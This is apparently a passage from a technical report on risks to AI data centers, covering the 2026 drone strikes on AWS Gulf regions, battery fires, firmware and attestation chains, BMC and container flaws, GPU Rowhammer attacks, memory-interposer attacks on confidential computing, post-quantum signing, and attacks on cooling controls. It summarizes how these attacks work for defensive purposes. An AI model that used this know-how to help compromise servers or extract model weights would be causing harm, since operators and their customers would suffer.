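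Operators mostly use simulations of their sites to show compliance, and these simulations are the weakest part of the system. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted a measured disturbance it was not fitted to. In one comparison with real events, a standard model's current was off by 112 percent in a deep voltage dip and 22 percent in a shallow one. Fitting the model to each event cut the errors to 9 and 6.6 percent, but the comparison did not include a test of the fitted model on a new event. The recorders that NERC recommends could supply the data for such tests.

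### Battery fires

Lithium-ion backup batteries add a fire risk. One overheated cell can ignite the next, and the fire can flare up again after it seems to be out. Donnellan and colleagues report that major data center fires have gradually become more frequent, and they call lithium-ion UPS batteries a clear contributing factor. They caution that the rapid construction of new sites may explain part of the increase.

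The Energy Incident Register suggests a steeper rise. DCD reported in 2026 that its count of fires and power failures had doubled since 2024. Because the count combines the two, fires alone may have risen more or less. If the number of data centers had grown by 30 percent over the same period, incidents per site would be up by about 54 percent. More thorough reporting could also raise the count. To tell whether lithium-ion batteries are more dangerous than the older lead-acid type, analysts would need to compare fires per unit of installed capacity.

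Donnellan and colleagues describe very sensitive smoke detectors combined with water sprinklers as the most widely recognized fire protection. These systems can also shut down a working data hall by accident. The share of serious outages that operators blamed on fire suppression rose by six percentage points in 2025, but that is only about six answers in a sample of 96. Putting energy storage in the racks could make it harder to choose fire protection, because any lithium-ion batteries used would sit beside the servers instead of in a separate room.

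## Drone strikes on data centers and protection by distance

A battery fire usually shuts down only one building, so cloud companies let customers keep copies of their work in other buildings nearby. In March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in less than a day, and many of the nearby copies became unusable too. By September, Amazon had given up on recovering some of the data.

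### The strikes of March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its network into regions. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three availability zones, numbered 1 to 3. Each zone is one or more data centers that should keep working if another zone fails.

According to AWS's public incident log, objects struck a data center in zone 2 on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. More backup generators would not have helped, because firefighters shut off both the grid supply and the generators. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power.

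For the next 17 hours, the other two zones took over most of the work. AWS designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the loss of any one zone, and S3 kept working normally. Then zone 3 lost power too. S3 began to reject many requests, and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, although those already running in zone 1 continued. The tools that customers needed to manage their servers and move their work elsewhere also failed.

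A zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the Bahrain notices, places the first sign of trouble there three minutes before AWS reported the new problems in the UAE.

About 36 hours after the first strike, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE sites and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting did further damage. The outage disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. In November, AWS still listed Bedrock and SageMaker, its services for running and building AI models, as disrupted in the UAE.

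| Date | Event | AWS's estimate of recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE zone 2 loses power | Several hours |
| 2 March | UAE zone 3 and one Bahrain zone lose power | At least a day |
| 3 March | AWS confirms drone strikes | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | AWS declares the whole Bahrain region unavailable | Several months |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in UAE zone 2 or only in Bahrain | No date |

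AWS said it could not restore data and servers that existed only at its UAE and Bahrain sites, and that it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) made a broader claim in September, that the sites themselves could not restart. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that AWS has not disclosed how much data was lost or how many customers lost it.

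### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, claimed responsibility for the March strikes. The IRGC said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS confirmed the damage and blamed the conflict, but did not confirm the motive. Direct hits on two sites make deliberate targeting plausible. The first Bahrain strike is weaker evidence because the drone landed near the building and may have been aimed at something else.

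The date of the second Bahrain failure is less certain. AWS says a second zone failed in April and the region then became unavailable. But a notice republished by the outage tracker IsDown (2026) described trouble in another Bahrain zone by 24 March. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported a strike on 1 April, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

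On 21 July, the IRGC claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. BTW Media found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. Amazon's cloud region there was already down, so the outage is not evidence for the claim.

### Why three zones were not enough

Availability zones are close together so that they can hold identical data. A bank's database, for example, may wait for a second zone to confirm each payment before completing it. Light takes about one millisecond to travel through 100 kilometers of fiber and back, so the wait is hardly noticeable. For a copy in Europe, 5,000 kilometers away, the wait would be at least 50 milliseconds. A program that makes 1,000 such updates in a row would spend at least 50 seconds waiting, instead of about one second.

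Placing zones tens of kilometers apart is ample protection against a fire, a burst pipe or a failed transformer. But it offers little protection against long-range drones, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometers and so reach every zone in a region. Even Bahrain and the UAE's main cities, which are 400 to 500 kilometers apart, were both within range. The calculation that makes three zones look safe assumes that they fail independently, but a single military campaign can disable all three.

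One attack is enough to prove that availability zones can fail together, but not to estimate how likely such an attack is in Virginia or Finland. AWS's Gulf sites were also general cloud data centers, so what happened there is only indirect evidence about large training clusters.

### Copying, moving or waiting

Customers who already had a copy of their data in another region were in the best position. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that remote backups are the customer's responsibility. A customer could pay for three zones in one region and believe the data was safe, yet have no copy outside that region.

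Customers without a remote copy could still move their data while some zones worked. The two UAE failures were 17 hours apart, although TeleGeography calls the strikes simultaneous, and this gave customers valuable time to copy data. During those hours, AWS mostly advised them to use the other UAE zones, but also mentioned other regions. It told all customers to leave the region, if they could, only after zone 3 failed. In Bahrain, customers had at least three weeks between the first and second failures, and AWS says most of them moved out in that time.

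Moving a service to another region depends on cloud services that the attack may have damaged. Kong, a company that manages traffic between software systems, restored a read-only version of its Middle East service within about 14 hours of the second UAE failure. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that key AWS services needed for the move had begun working only about an hour earlier. Errors rose again on 23 March, and on 2 April Kong declared an indefinite outage. A company that had moved from the UAE to Bahrain would have had to move again, so a backup region should be outside the conflict.

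Customers who waited for repairs fared worst. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice to users of its cloud database, listed no recovery option for data held only in Bahrain. AWS says most UAE customers have re-established their work elsewhere, but it gives no numbers and does not account for the customers who lost everything.

AI companies also need accelerators to recover, because a copy of a model is useless without them. Even ordinary servers took longer than usual to obtain in the surviving UAE zones on the first day. Haranas quotes the head of an AWS partner company as saying that capacity for running AI models is already scarce. An operator that needs to recover within hours therefore has to reserve accelerators in another region or plan to displace less important work there.

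### Protecting the site itself

Physical protection can make an attack less damaging, but each measure works only against certain threats.

| Protection | Useful against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-off distance | Vehicle bombs | Drones and missiles fly over it |
| Hardened walls and roofs | Fragments, near misses, small warheads | Equipment outdoors stays exposed |
| Air defense | Drones and missiles | Some get through |
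| Separated power and cooling plant | A single hit or fire | An attacker can strike again |
| Spare transformers and chillers | Months of waiting for replacements | They do not prevent the outage |

Stand-off distance is the distance between a building and the nearest place a vehicle can stop. It protects the building from explosions because blast pressure falls quickly with distance. As a rule, doubling the distance lets the same wall withstand about eight times as much explosive. The open ground also slows intruders, but it does not stop drones.

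Data centers are difficult to harden because the equipment that releases their heat usually stands outdoors. Chillers may be indoors, but cooling towers and dry coolers need open air. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes nearly 9,000 cubic meters of air a second. At 5 meters a second, that air needs an intake of about 1,700 square meters, a quarter of a soccer field, and an outlet of similar size. A bunker with openings that large would give little protection.

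An attacker can therefore put a hardened hall out of operation by destroying the thin metal coolers on its roof. The servers would survive, but liquid-cooled racks would have to shut down within minutes. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers, which would have the same problem. Seawater cooling might avoid this problem, because carrying away 100 megawatts with the same 10 °C rise takes only about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, which can flow through buried pipes. The intake would still need protection.

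Air defenses can also protect the outdoor equipment, but governments decide where to put them, and hospitals, airports and military bases need them too. The UAE has long operated American-made air-defense missiles, but drones still hit two data centers there.

Operators have more control over how far apart they place their equipment. Five coolers in one yard satisfy the N+1 rule, but one explosion could disable all of them. Placing them on different sides of the building, with separate pipes, pumps and cables, would usually leave some working. Operators could also agree with the fire service in advance on how to cut power to one hall at a time. In the UAE, this might have kept any undamaged halls running.

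Spare equipment matters most after an attack. AWS said early on that it had to repair cooling and power systems as well as the buildings. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a spare stored at another site could shorten the outage considerably.

The Gulf strikes are poor evidence for choosing among these measures because AWS has not published which equipment the drones destroyed, what protection the buildings had, or which repair took longest.

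### Training at several sites

Very large campuses put more equipment within reach of one attack. Tom's Hardware describes a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, it could hold two million GPUs. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement.

One alternative is to spread a training run over several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, and Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometers away. Usually, each site holds at least one complete copy of the model, and the sites add up their gradients over long-distance fiber at every step, as groups of accelerators do within one cluster.

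When distant sites train a model together, the amount of data they exchange is a bigger problem than the distance between them. A signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 20-second training step. But a gradient for a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per number, and sending it in 2 seconds requires 8 terabits a second. Modern long-distance fiber can carry that, but the capacity is expensive. The sites can also train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which requires far less capacity but is no longer the same calculation as ordinary training.

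If an attack destroys one of two such sites, the other still has the latest model. With half the accelerators left, the rest of the run would take about twice as long. The training software has to be able to continue without the missing site, as Meta's method does when a group of GPUs fails. If the operator instead splits a single copy of the model between the sites, losing either one stops the job.

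Storing checkpoints at a remote site protects the model much more cheaply than training at several sites. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model might take 14 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send that in about 19 minutes. Protecting the model is therefore a weak reason on its own to train at several sites. Doing so makes more sense for an operator that cannot get enough power in one place or must keep training after an attack.

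### Cable cuts

Training at several sites also makes the job depend on the fiber between them. Long-distance cables are cut about three times a year per 1,000 miles, according to older US figures usually attributed to the Federal Communications Commission. At that rate, a 1,000-kilometer link would have about two cuts a year, mostly from digging and other accidents. Each cut would stall a synchronous job unless the operator had a second cable on a different route, since one excavator can cut both cables in a shared trench.

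Undersea cables break often too. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts roughly 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide and attributes most of them to fishing and anchors. When cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic, and customers had slower connections but kept their service. Repairs can be slow in a war zone. Some took months after cables in the Red Sea were cut in early 2024, partly because repair ships needed permission to work off Yemen.

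A cable cut destroys no accelerators or data, so it usually causes a much smaller loss than a strike on a building. A cut is more dangerous when it coincides with a strike. Customers leaving the Gulf in March had to copy their data over long-distance cables, and a cut then could have trapped data that was still intact.

### Cost, delay and data-location law

Storing a copy of a model in another region costs far less than duplicating the whole service there. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for cloud storage, a copy of a 14-terabyte checkpoint costs about $300 a month. A second cluster the size of Microsoft's Atlanta site would cost another $24 billion. Most operators can afford the remote copy, but not to keep an equal number of accelerators idle in case of war.

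A distant copy of data usually runs slightly behind the original, so a disaster at the original site destroys the most recent changes. This lag matters more to a bank, for which losing a minute of payments is serious, than to an AI developer, which can rerun an hour of lost training. A bank can use nearby zones to handle everyday faults and keep a distant copy in case it loses a whole region.

The law may forbid storing a copy of the data abroad, which in a small country can leave every copy within range of the same attack. The UAE, for example, restricts moving patients' health records abroad, and when AWS advised customers to leave the region, it told them to take such rules into account.

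Governments can change these rules before a crisis. Ukraine did so about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and then moved important government data to data centers elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a Ukrainian government data center. Other countries could let customers store encrypted copies abroad if the keys stay at home, although customers would then need a second safe place for the keys.

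## Security tests of processors, firmware and hardware encryption

Operators use a series of checks built into the hardware to protect a model from people whom distance and walls don't keep out, such as someone who rents a server in the same building or comes in to repair one. Since 2025, researchers have found ways around several of these checks. Updates fixed many of the flaws, but no update can stop an attacker from tapping a server's memory directly or replace a signature algorithm that the factory built permanently into a chip.

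### A chain of checks

Each protection in the chain relies on the ones before it:

1. A root of trust is a protected component, usually inside a chip, whose first instructions nobody can change. It starts first and checks what starts next.
2. Signed firmware carries a digital signature from its maker. The root of trust refuses to start firmware with an invalid signature.
3. Measured boot records what actually started. Each program computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the next program before starting it, and stores the hash where later software cannot erase it.
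4. Attestation sends this record, signed by the chip, to somebody outside the machine.
5. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data in memory and on the links between chips, so that the server's administrators and operating system cannot read it.
6. Customer isolation keeps one customer's programs away from another's.

Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so malicious code there can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk.

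A valid signature shows who made the firmware but does not show that it is safe. Eclypsium's *NSA guidance on UEFI Secure Boot* points out that signed startup programs can contain known flaws, and that servers typically do not update their lists of banned programs automatically. Measured boot helps because it records which version started.

Encryption also varies between generations of hardware. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data moving to and from the main processor but not data in the GPU's own memory, which sits inside the same sealed package as the chip. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin is its first rack in which confidential computing covers the processors, GPUs and NVLink connections.

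### One attestation, step by step

A company that wants to run its model on a rented server can store the model encrypted and keep the decryption key on its own computers. A program on those computers, called a verifier, determines whether to release the key.

1. The verifier sends the server a random number, the challenge. An old report will not contain this number, so the server cannot reuse one. This assumes that nobody can predict the challenge.
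2. The main processor and the GPU each prepare a report containing the challenge and the hashes from startup. The processor's report also contains a new public key, whose private half stays inside the customer's protected virtual machine. This assumes that the root of trust recorded the hashes correctly.
3. Each chip signs its report with a private key that it has had since manufacture. This assumes that nobody has extracted the key.
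4. The verifier checks the signatures and the certificates that link each chip's key to its manufacturer. This assumes that the manufacturer protects its own keys and that nobody can forge a signature.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. This assumes that the list is current and the approved versions have no serious flaws.
6. The verifier encrypts the model's key with the public key from the processor's report and sends it. Only the protected virtual machine can decrypt it. This assumes that the machine has not changed since the report, that its memory is really unreadable from outside, and that the GPU that signed is the one it is using.

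Healthy GPUs can also fail attestation. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, so that the GPUs can stay in use. This changed the attestation measurements, and the repaired GPUs failed attestation with certain driver versions. A strict verifier would have withheld the key from them, so the repair would have caused an outage. An operator who sees many such false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

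### Flaws in the management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators control a server remotely, even when its operating system is off. It can restart the server, change its startup settings and install firmware, so whoever controls the BMC has great power over the server.

In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's baseboard management controller (BMC) software, which many server makers use. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could bypass the login and then install malicious firmware, restart the server endlessly or damage it permanently. AMI released a fix the same month, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware before operators could install it.

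In a second case, NVIDIA's researchers found a way to get altered firmware past the signature check on BMCs made by Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers. Supermicro fixed the flaw in January 2025. In September, the security firm Binarly showed a way around the fix and another flaw that defeated the BMC's root of trust on some boards. The problem was how the software decided which parts of the firmware to check, not the signature algorithm. An attacker would already need administrator access to the BMC, but could then stay on the server through reinstallations. Supermicro again released new firmware.

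In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the AMI flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited, making it the first BMC flaw on that list. CISA did not say how often attackers had used it or against whom. The public evidence for the other attacks in this section comes from researchers' demonstrations, which show that the attacks are possible but not how common they are.

Operators can reduce the danger by keeping BMCs on a separate management network that customers and the internet cannot reach. But if every BMC on that network can contact every other, one compromised controller could give an attacker access to the whole cluster. Dividing the network into small isolated groups limits how many machines an attacker can reach from one controller.

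### Isolating customers on shared servers

Many AI services run customers' programs in containers, packages that share one operating system. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. According to Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure*, a malicious container could use a three-line file to take full control of the server, and the flaw affected managed AI services at every major cloud provider. An attacker needed only permission to run a container, which these services sell. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

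Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers alone. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because each customer gets a separate operating system, although the software that runs the virtual machines can have flaws too.

Renting out whole servers keeps customers from sharing a machine at the same time, but one customer can still endanger the next. A customer with full control of a server may be able to alter its firmware in ways that persist after the rental ends. Guo and Tomlinson name such rentals as one way to attack a server's startup firmware. They also warn that a GPU whose memory has not been cleared can expose one customer's data to the next. The provider therefore has to clear the memory and check all the firmware between customers. Eclypsium, which sells tools for such checks, correctly notes that installing the latest firmware is not enough, because an intruder may have changed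 something before the update.

Large training jobs usually occupy whole servers, so container escapes matter more for services with many small customers.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Reading some rows repeatedly and quickly can make charge leak from neighboring rows and flip their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access. *GPUHammer* (2025) first showed it on NVIDIA GPUs, with eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000 workstation card. The same tests flipped none on an A100 data center GPU or a laptop's RTX 3080.

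In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read other programs' GPU memory, including encryption keys and model weights. The team also altered one instruction in a mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80 percent to zero, and took over the server's operating system.

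Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave access to the server's main memory. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory, the type on the A6000, were vulnerable. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that both attacks work only if the server's IOMMU is off, which is the default. The IOMMU limits what a GPU can reach in main memory.

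NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on memory error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. It can slow a GPU by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later defeated error correction by flipping two or three bits so close together that it could not repair them.

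In all of these attacks, the attacker only has to be able to run an ordinary program on the GPU.

| Attack | Vulnerable hardware | Settings | Result | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Error correction off | Less accurate models | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer, GeForge | Most GDDR6 GPUs tested | Error correction and IOMMU off | Access to main memory | Error correction or IOMMU |
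| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Error correction off | Control of the server | Error correction |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Error correction on (A6000) | Crashes, control of the server | Partial only |

GPUThor can also put GPUs out of service. With error correction on, it crashed the A6000 about once an hour, and the team estimates that it would crash an A5000 every 20 minutes. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an A5000 under constant attack could be down half the time. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had so many uncorrectable errors that it reported that it needed replacement.

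Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack that then took control of the server lasted less than two minutes. An operator watching the error counts might notice such a long search, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* reports that NVIDIA advises keeping error correction and the IOMMU on, monitoring errors and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a notice to research computing centers, adds that GPUThor has no CVE number, the standard label for a security flaw. Software that searches for flaws by these numbers would miss it.

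Nobody has yet flipped bits this way on the GPUs that train the largest models. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and GPUThor had no effect on the HBM cards the team tested. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that GPUThor also failed on GDDR7, a newer type of workstation memory. These results are reassuring only about the methods tried so far. On the A6000, GPUHammer flipped 2 bits in each bank, or section, of memory, and a year later GPUThor flipped 14,311. NVIDIA says in its notice that GPUs up to the Blackwell generation may be affected. Newer GPUs can confine a memory error to the program that caused it, which makes crashes less disruptive. Lin and colleagues expect that this would not prevent a takeover if someone flipped three bits together.

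Companies rate the danger differently. Google paid the GPUBreach team $600. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, this suggests that Google was not very worried, since it has paid up to $43,000 for flaws in Chrome. The reward may reflect the risk to Google's own cloud more than the risk to providers that rent out the vulnerable cards.

### Tapping the memory of a confidential server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing. A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack requires placing a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. Intel's versions of confidential computing are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

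| Attack | Memory type | Protection defeated | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | About $50 | Reads protected data or defeats attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Extracts an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extracts keys and forges attestation reports |

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognize repeated values and gradually work out a secret key. The Battering RAM device behaves like normal memory while the server starts and checks itself, then redirects some of the processor's reads and writes.

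TEE.fail extracts a chip's attestation key, which is assumed never to leave the chip. With the stolen key, an attacker can run a customer's model on an unprotected machine while the verifier receives a valid report. TEE.fail also shows that the attack undermines confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs without touching the GPU's memory, because that protection depends on the main processor's report.

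An update cannot fully repair existing chips, because the processor would need to encrypt the same data differently each time and detect old data that someone has put back. Intel's first version of SGX did both, but could protect only a few hundred megabytes. Intel dropped both protections so that SGX could cover the much larger memory of a server. NVIDIA's Vera processor uses a different kind of memory module, so the published circuit boards would not fit it, but this does not show that Vera is safe.

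### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD say that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. One argument for their position is that stronger encryption would use memory and slow every customer down to stop an attack that requires opening a server. Another is that cloud companies already guard their buildings. Confidential computing also still helps protect against network intruders and dishonest administrators who can log in but cannot enter the data hall.

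The case against relying on a data center's guards is that customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as protecting data even from data center operators, who have physical access to the servers. Guards also can't stop an attacker from extracting an attestation key from a server at home and using it to forge reports. One stolen key can be enough, until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes it.

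Customers can limit that danger by accepting reports only from chips that the provider has confirmed are in its own buildings. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's guards and record-keeping, but the hardware then no longer removes the need for that trust. Physical attacks are therefore a serious gap in protection for a customer renting from an unfamiliar company.

Many people have access to a rented facility. An AI company may rent servers from a cloud provider that rents the hall from a landlord, who may pay another firm to run the building, as CyrusOne does. Guards, electricians, cooling technicians and the server maker's repair staff may all get within reach of the racks. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs failed at the same rate as the cluster in Meta's Llama 3 training run, it would have 47 failures a day. If one in five of those failures required a technician to open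 a server, that would happen about nine times a day.

Installing one of these circuit boards requires shutting down the server and removing a memory module. An unexplained shutdown should therefore raise an alarm, but an attacker could disguise it as a repair. Locked racks, cameras, a second person at every repair and a sensor that records when someone opens a server all make this harder. Someone also has to look inside the server afterward, because Battering RAM behaves normally during startup, so a server containing it can still pass attestation.

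### Why firmware signing depends on mathematics

To sign firmware, the maker computes a hash of the firmware and combines it with a private key to produce a signature. The device computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits, which reveals any change to the firmware since signing.

The signature check is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one or forge a signature some other way. For RSA, a widely used method, this depends on the difficulty of factoring a number, typically of 617 digits or more, into two primes. Elliptic-curve signatures depend on a different problem. If an attacker found a fast way to solve the problem behind a maker's signatures, the root of trust in every device with that maker's public key would accept malicious firmware as genuine and start it. The records used for attestation would then no longer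 be reliable. Spare machines from the same maker would accept the firmware too, making this a common-cause failure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

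Operators therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect their firmware signatures. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The H100 signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve key. If that assumption holds for the key's curve, an attacker might eventually forge reports without touching a server.

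Others are less alarmed. A security executive quoted in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) said two days before the companies' statement that nobody had broken RSA. US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The disagreement hardly matters to an operator about to buy hardware, because the machines will be in use for years and may be impossible to change later.

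### Replacing keys that are built into hardware

The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends LMS or XMSS for firmware signatures and ML-DSA for signatures in general use (Stern, 2026). The security of LMS and XMSS depends only on hash functions. ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions.

Recent research supports using hash-based signatures for firmware. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than previously known attacks, which are also far from practical. The lattice-based signature scheme ML-DSA is therefore still safe to use, but the reviewers expect the attack to improve. The attack does not apply to the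 hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS.

In the hash-based signature schemes LMS and XMSS, each key can sign only a limited number of times because every signature uses up a one-time part of the key. Using the same part twice can let an attacker forge signatures, so the firmware maker must keep an exact count of the parts used, even when restoring its signing equipment from a backup. These schemes suit firmware, which makers sign perhaps a few dozen times a year, much better than a web server that signs thousands of times a minute.

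How hard it is to switch a device to a new signature algorithm depends on where it stores its signature-checking code. If the code is in ordinary firmware, the maker can add the new algorithm and public key through an update signed the old way, but must do so before attackers can forge the old signatures. If the code is in permanent memory inside the chip, an update cannot change it. Later boot stages can use new signatures, but the first stage will still accept the old kind, and the only complete remedy is a new chip. Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, calls this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later".

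Makers can sign each release with both the old and the new method during the transition. Signing is usually easy, but Encryption Consulting says the devices that have to check the new signatures are usually the bottleneck.

Encrypted connections are more urgent to protect than signatures because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it years later, while a forged signature is useful only once forging becomes possible. Software can usually change how connections are encrypted. Roots of trust are less urgent but take much longer to change, and the NSA warns that the lead time can easily be a decade. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that the deadline for federal agencies has moved from 2035 to 2030. A GPU bought in January 2027 with the usual five-year life will still be running in 2031.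 Most commercial AI data centers are not bound by these rules, but they can ask their suppliers for the same hardware.

Until then, operators can make forged firmware harder to deliver by protecting the management network. An attacker still needs a way to install it, even if the signature check fails to detect the forgery.

### Patching firmware on a busy cluster

Firmware fixes are disruptive to install because many require a restart. A server's BMC, main processor, GPUs, network cards and drives also each have their own firmware, with its own updates.

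For a synchronous training job, updating everything at once can be the cheapest method. Take the AIReSim example of a job on 4,096 servers with 64 spares and a 20-minute recovery, and suppose that an update takes 30 minutes:

| Method | Training time lost | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| All servers at once | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 64 servers at a time | 21 hours | At least 32 hours |
| Only when a server fails | Almost none | At least 114 days |

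Updating in groups is slow because the job has to restart each time a new group of servers joins. The last method puts an updated spare into the job whenever a server fails, which happens about 36 times a day. This avoids extra restarts but leaves a known flaw unfixed for almost four months. At a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta, stopping everything for 50 minutes would cost about $460,000. Doing so every month would cost about $5.5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of the site but enough to tempt an operator to postpone a fix.

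Updating everything at once is also the riskiest method, because one faulty release could disable the whole cluster. Operators can reduce the risk by first running the new firmware on the spare servers for a few days. Services that answer users can avoid updating everything at once more easily, by updating one replica at a time while the others handle the traffic.

During a gradual update, the attestation verifier has to accept both the old and the new firmware. An attacker could exploit this by reinstalling the old version, which still has a valid signature and a known flaw. Operators should therefore remove the old version from the approved list as soon as the last server is updated, and choose hardware that blocks rollback to earlier firmware.

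## Attacks on cooling and power controls

An attacker who cannot get past a server's firmware checks may still be able to shut the server down by stopping the pump that cools it. The operational technology (OT) that runs the pumps, chillers and switchgear is often older and less protected than the servers.

### From the sensor to the pump

In a liquid-cooled hall, the controls work roughly like this:

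1. Sensors measure the coolant's temperature, flow and pressure, and meters measure the electricity.
2. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the readings with target values called setpoints. It then changes the speed of a pump or opens a valve. Similar controllers run the chillers and the switchgear, which connects the building to the grid or the generators.
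3. The building management system (BMS) collects readings from the controllers, raises alarms and lets staff change the setpoints.
4. Staff, contractors and outside analysis services connect to the BMS, often remotely.

An intruder who reaches the BMS or a controller can change setpoints or switch equipment off. Someone who falsifies a sensor reading doesn't need to break into either, because the controller, working as designed, will act on the false temperature. A tenant (a customer who rents space or computing in the building) can cause harm without touching the controls, by making the servers produce more heat or bigger power swings than the cooling and power equipment can handle.

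### Old equipment that trusts its network

*OT security* (O'Brien, 2025), written for Uptime Institute, reports that many operators still use operational technology (OT) that is ten or more years old. Manufacturers and maintenance contractors support this equipment remotely through web pages, and services that predict failures need its data in the cloud. Commands usually travel over BACnet or Modbus, which were designed for networks where every device could be trusted. In their basic forms, neither protocol checks who sent a command, so a controller will accept commands from anyone who can reach it.

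Claroty's *State of CPS Security* covers more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centers. Of the BMS devices, 88 percent used insecure protocols and 40 percent ran outdated firmware. Only one of 3,695 cooling devices was directly on the internet, but a third communicated with an exposed system, which an attacker would have to break into first. Claroty also points out that backup equipment often has the same flaws as the primary equipment. The company sells protection for such equipment, so it has an interest in reporting alarming figures.

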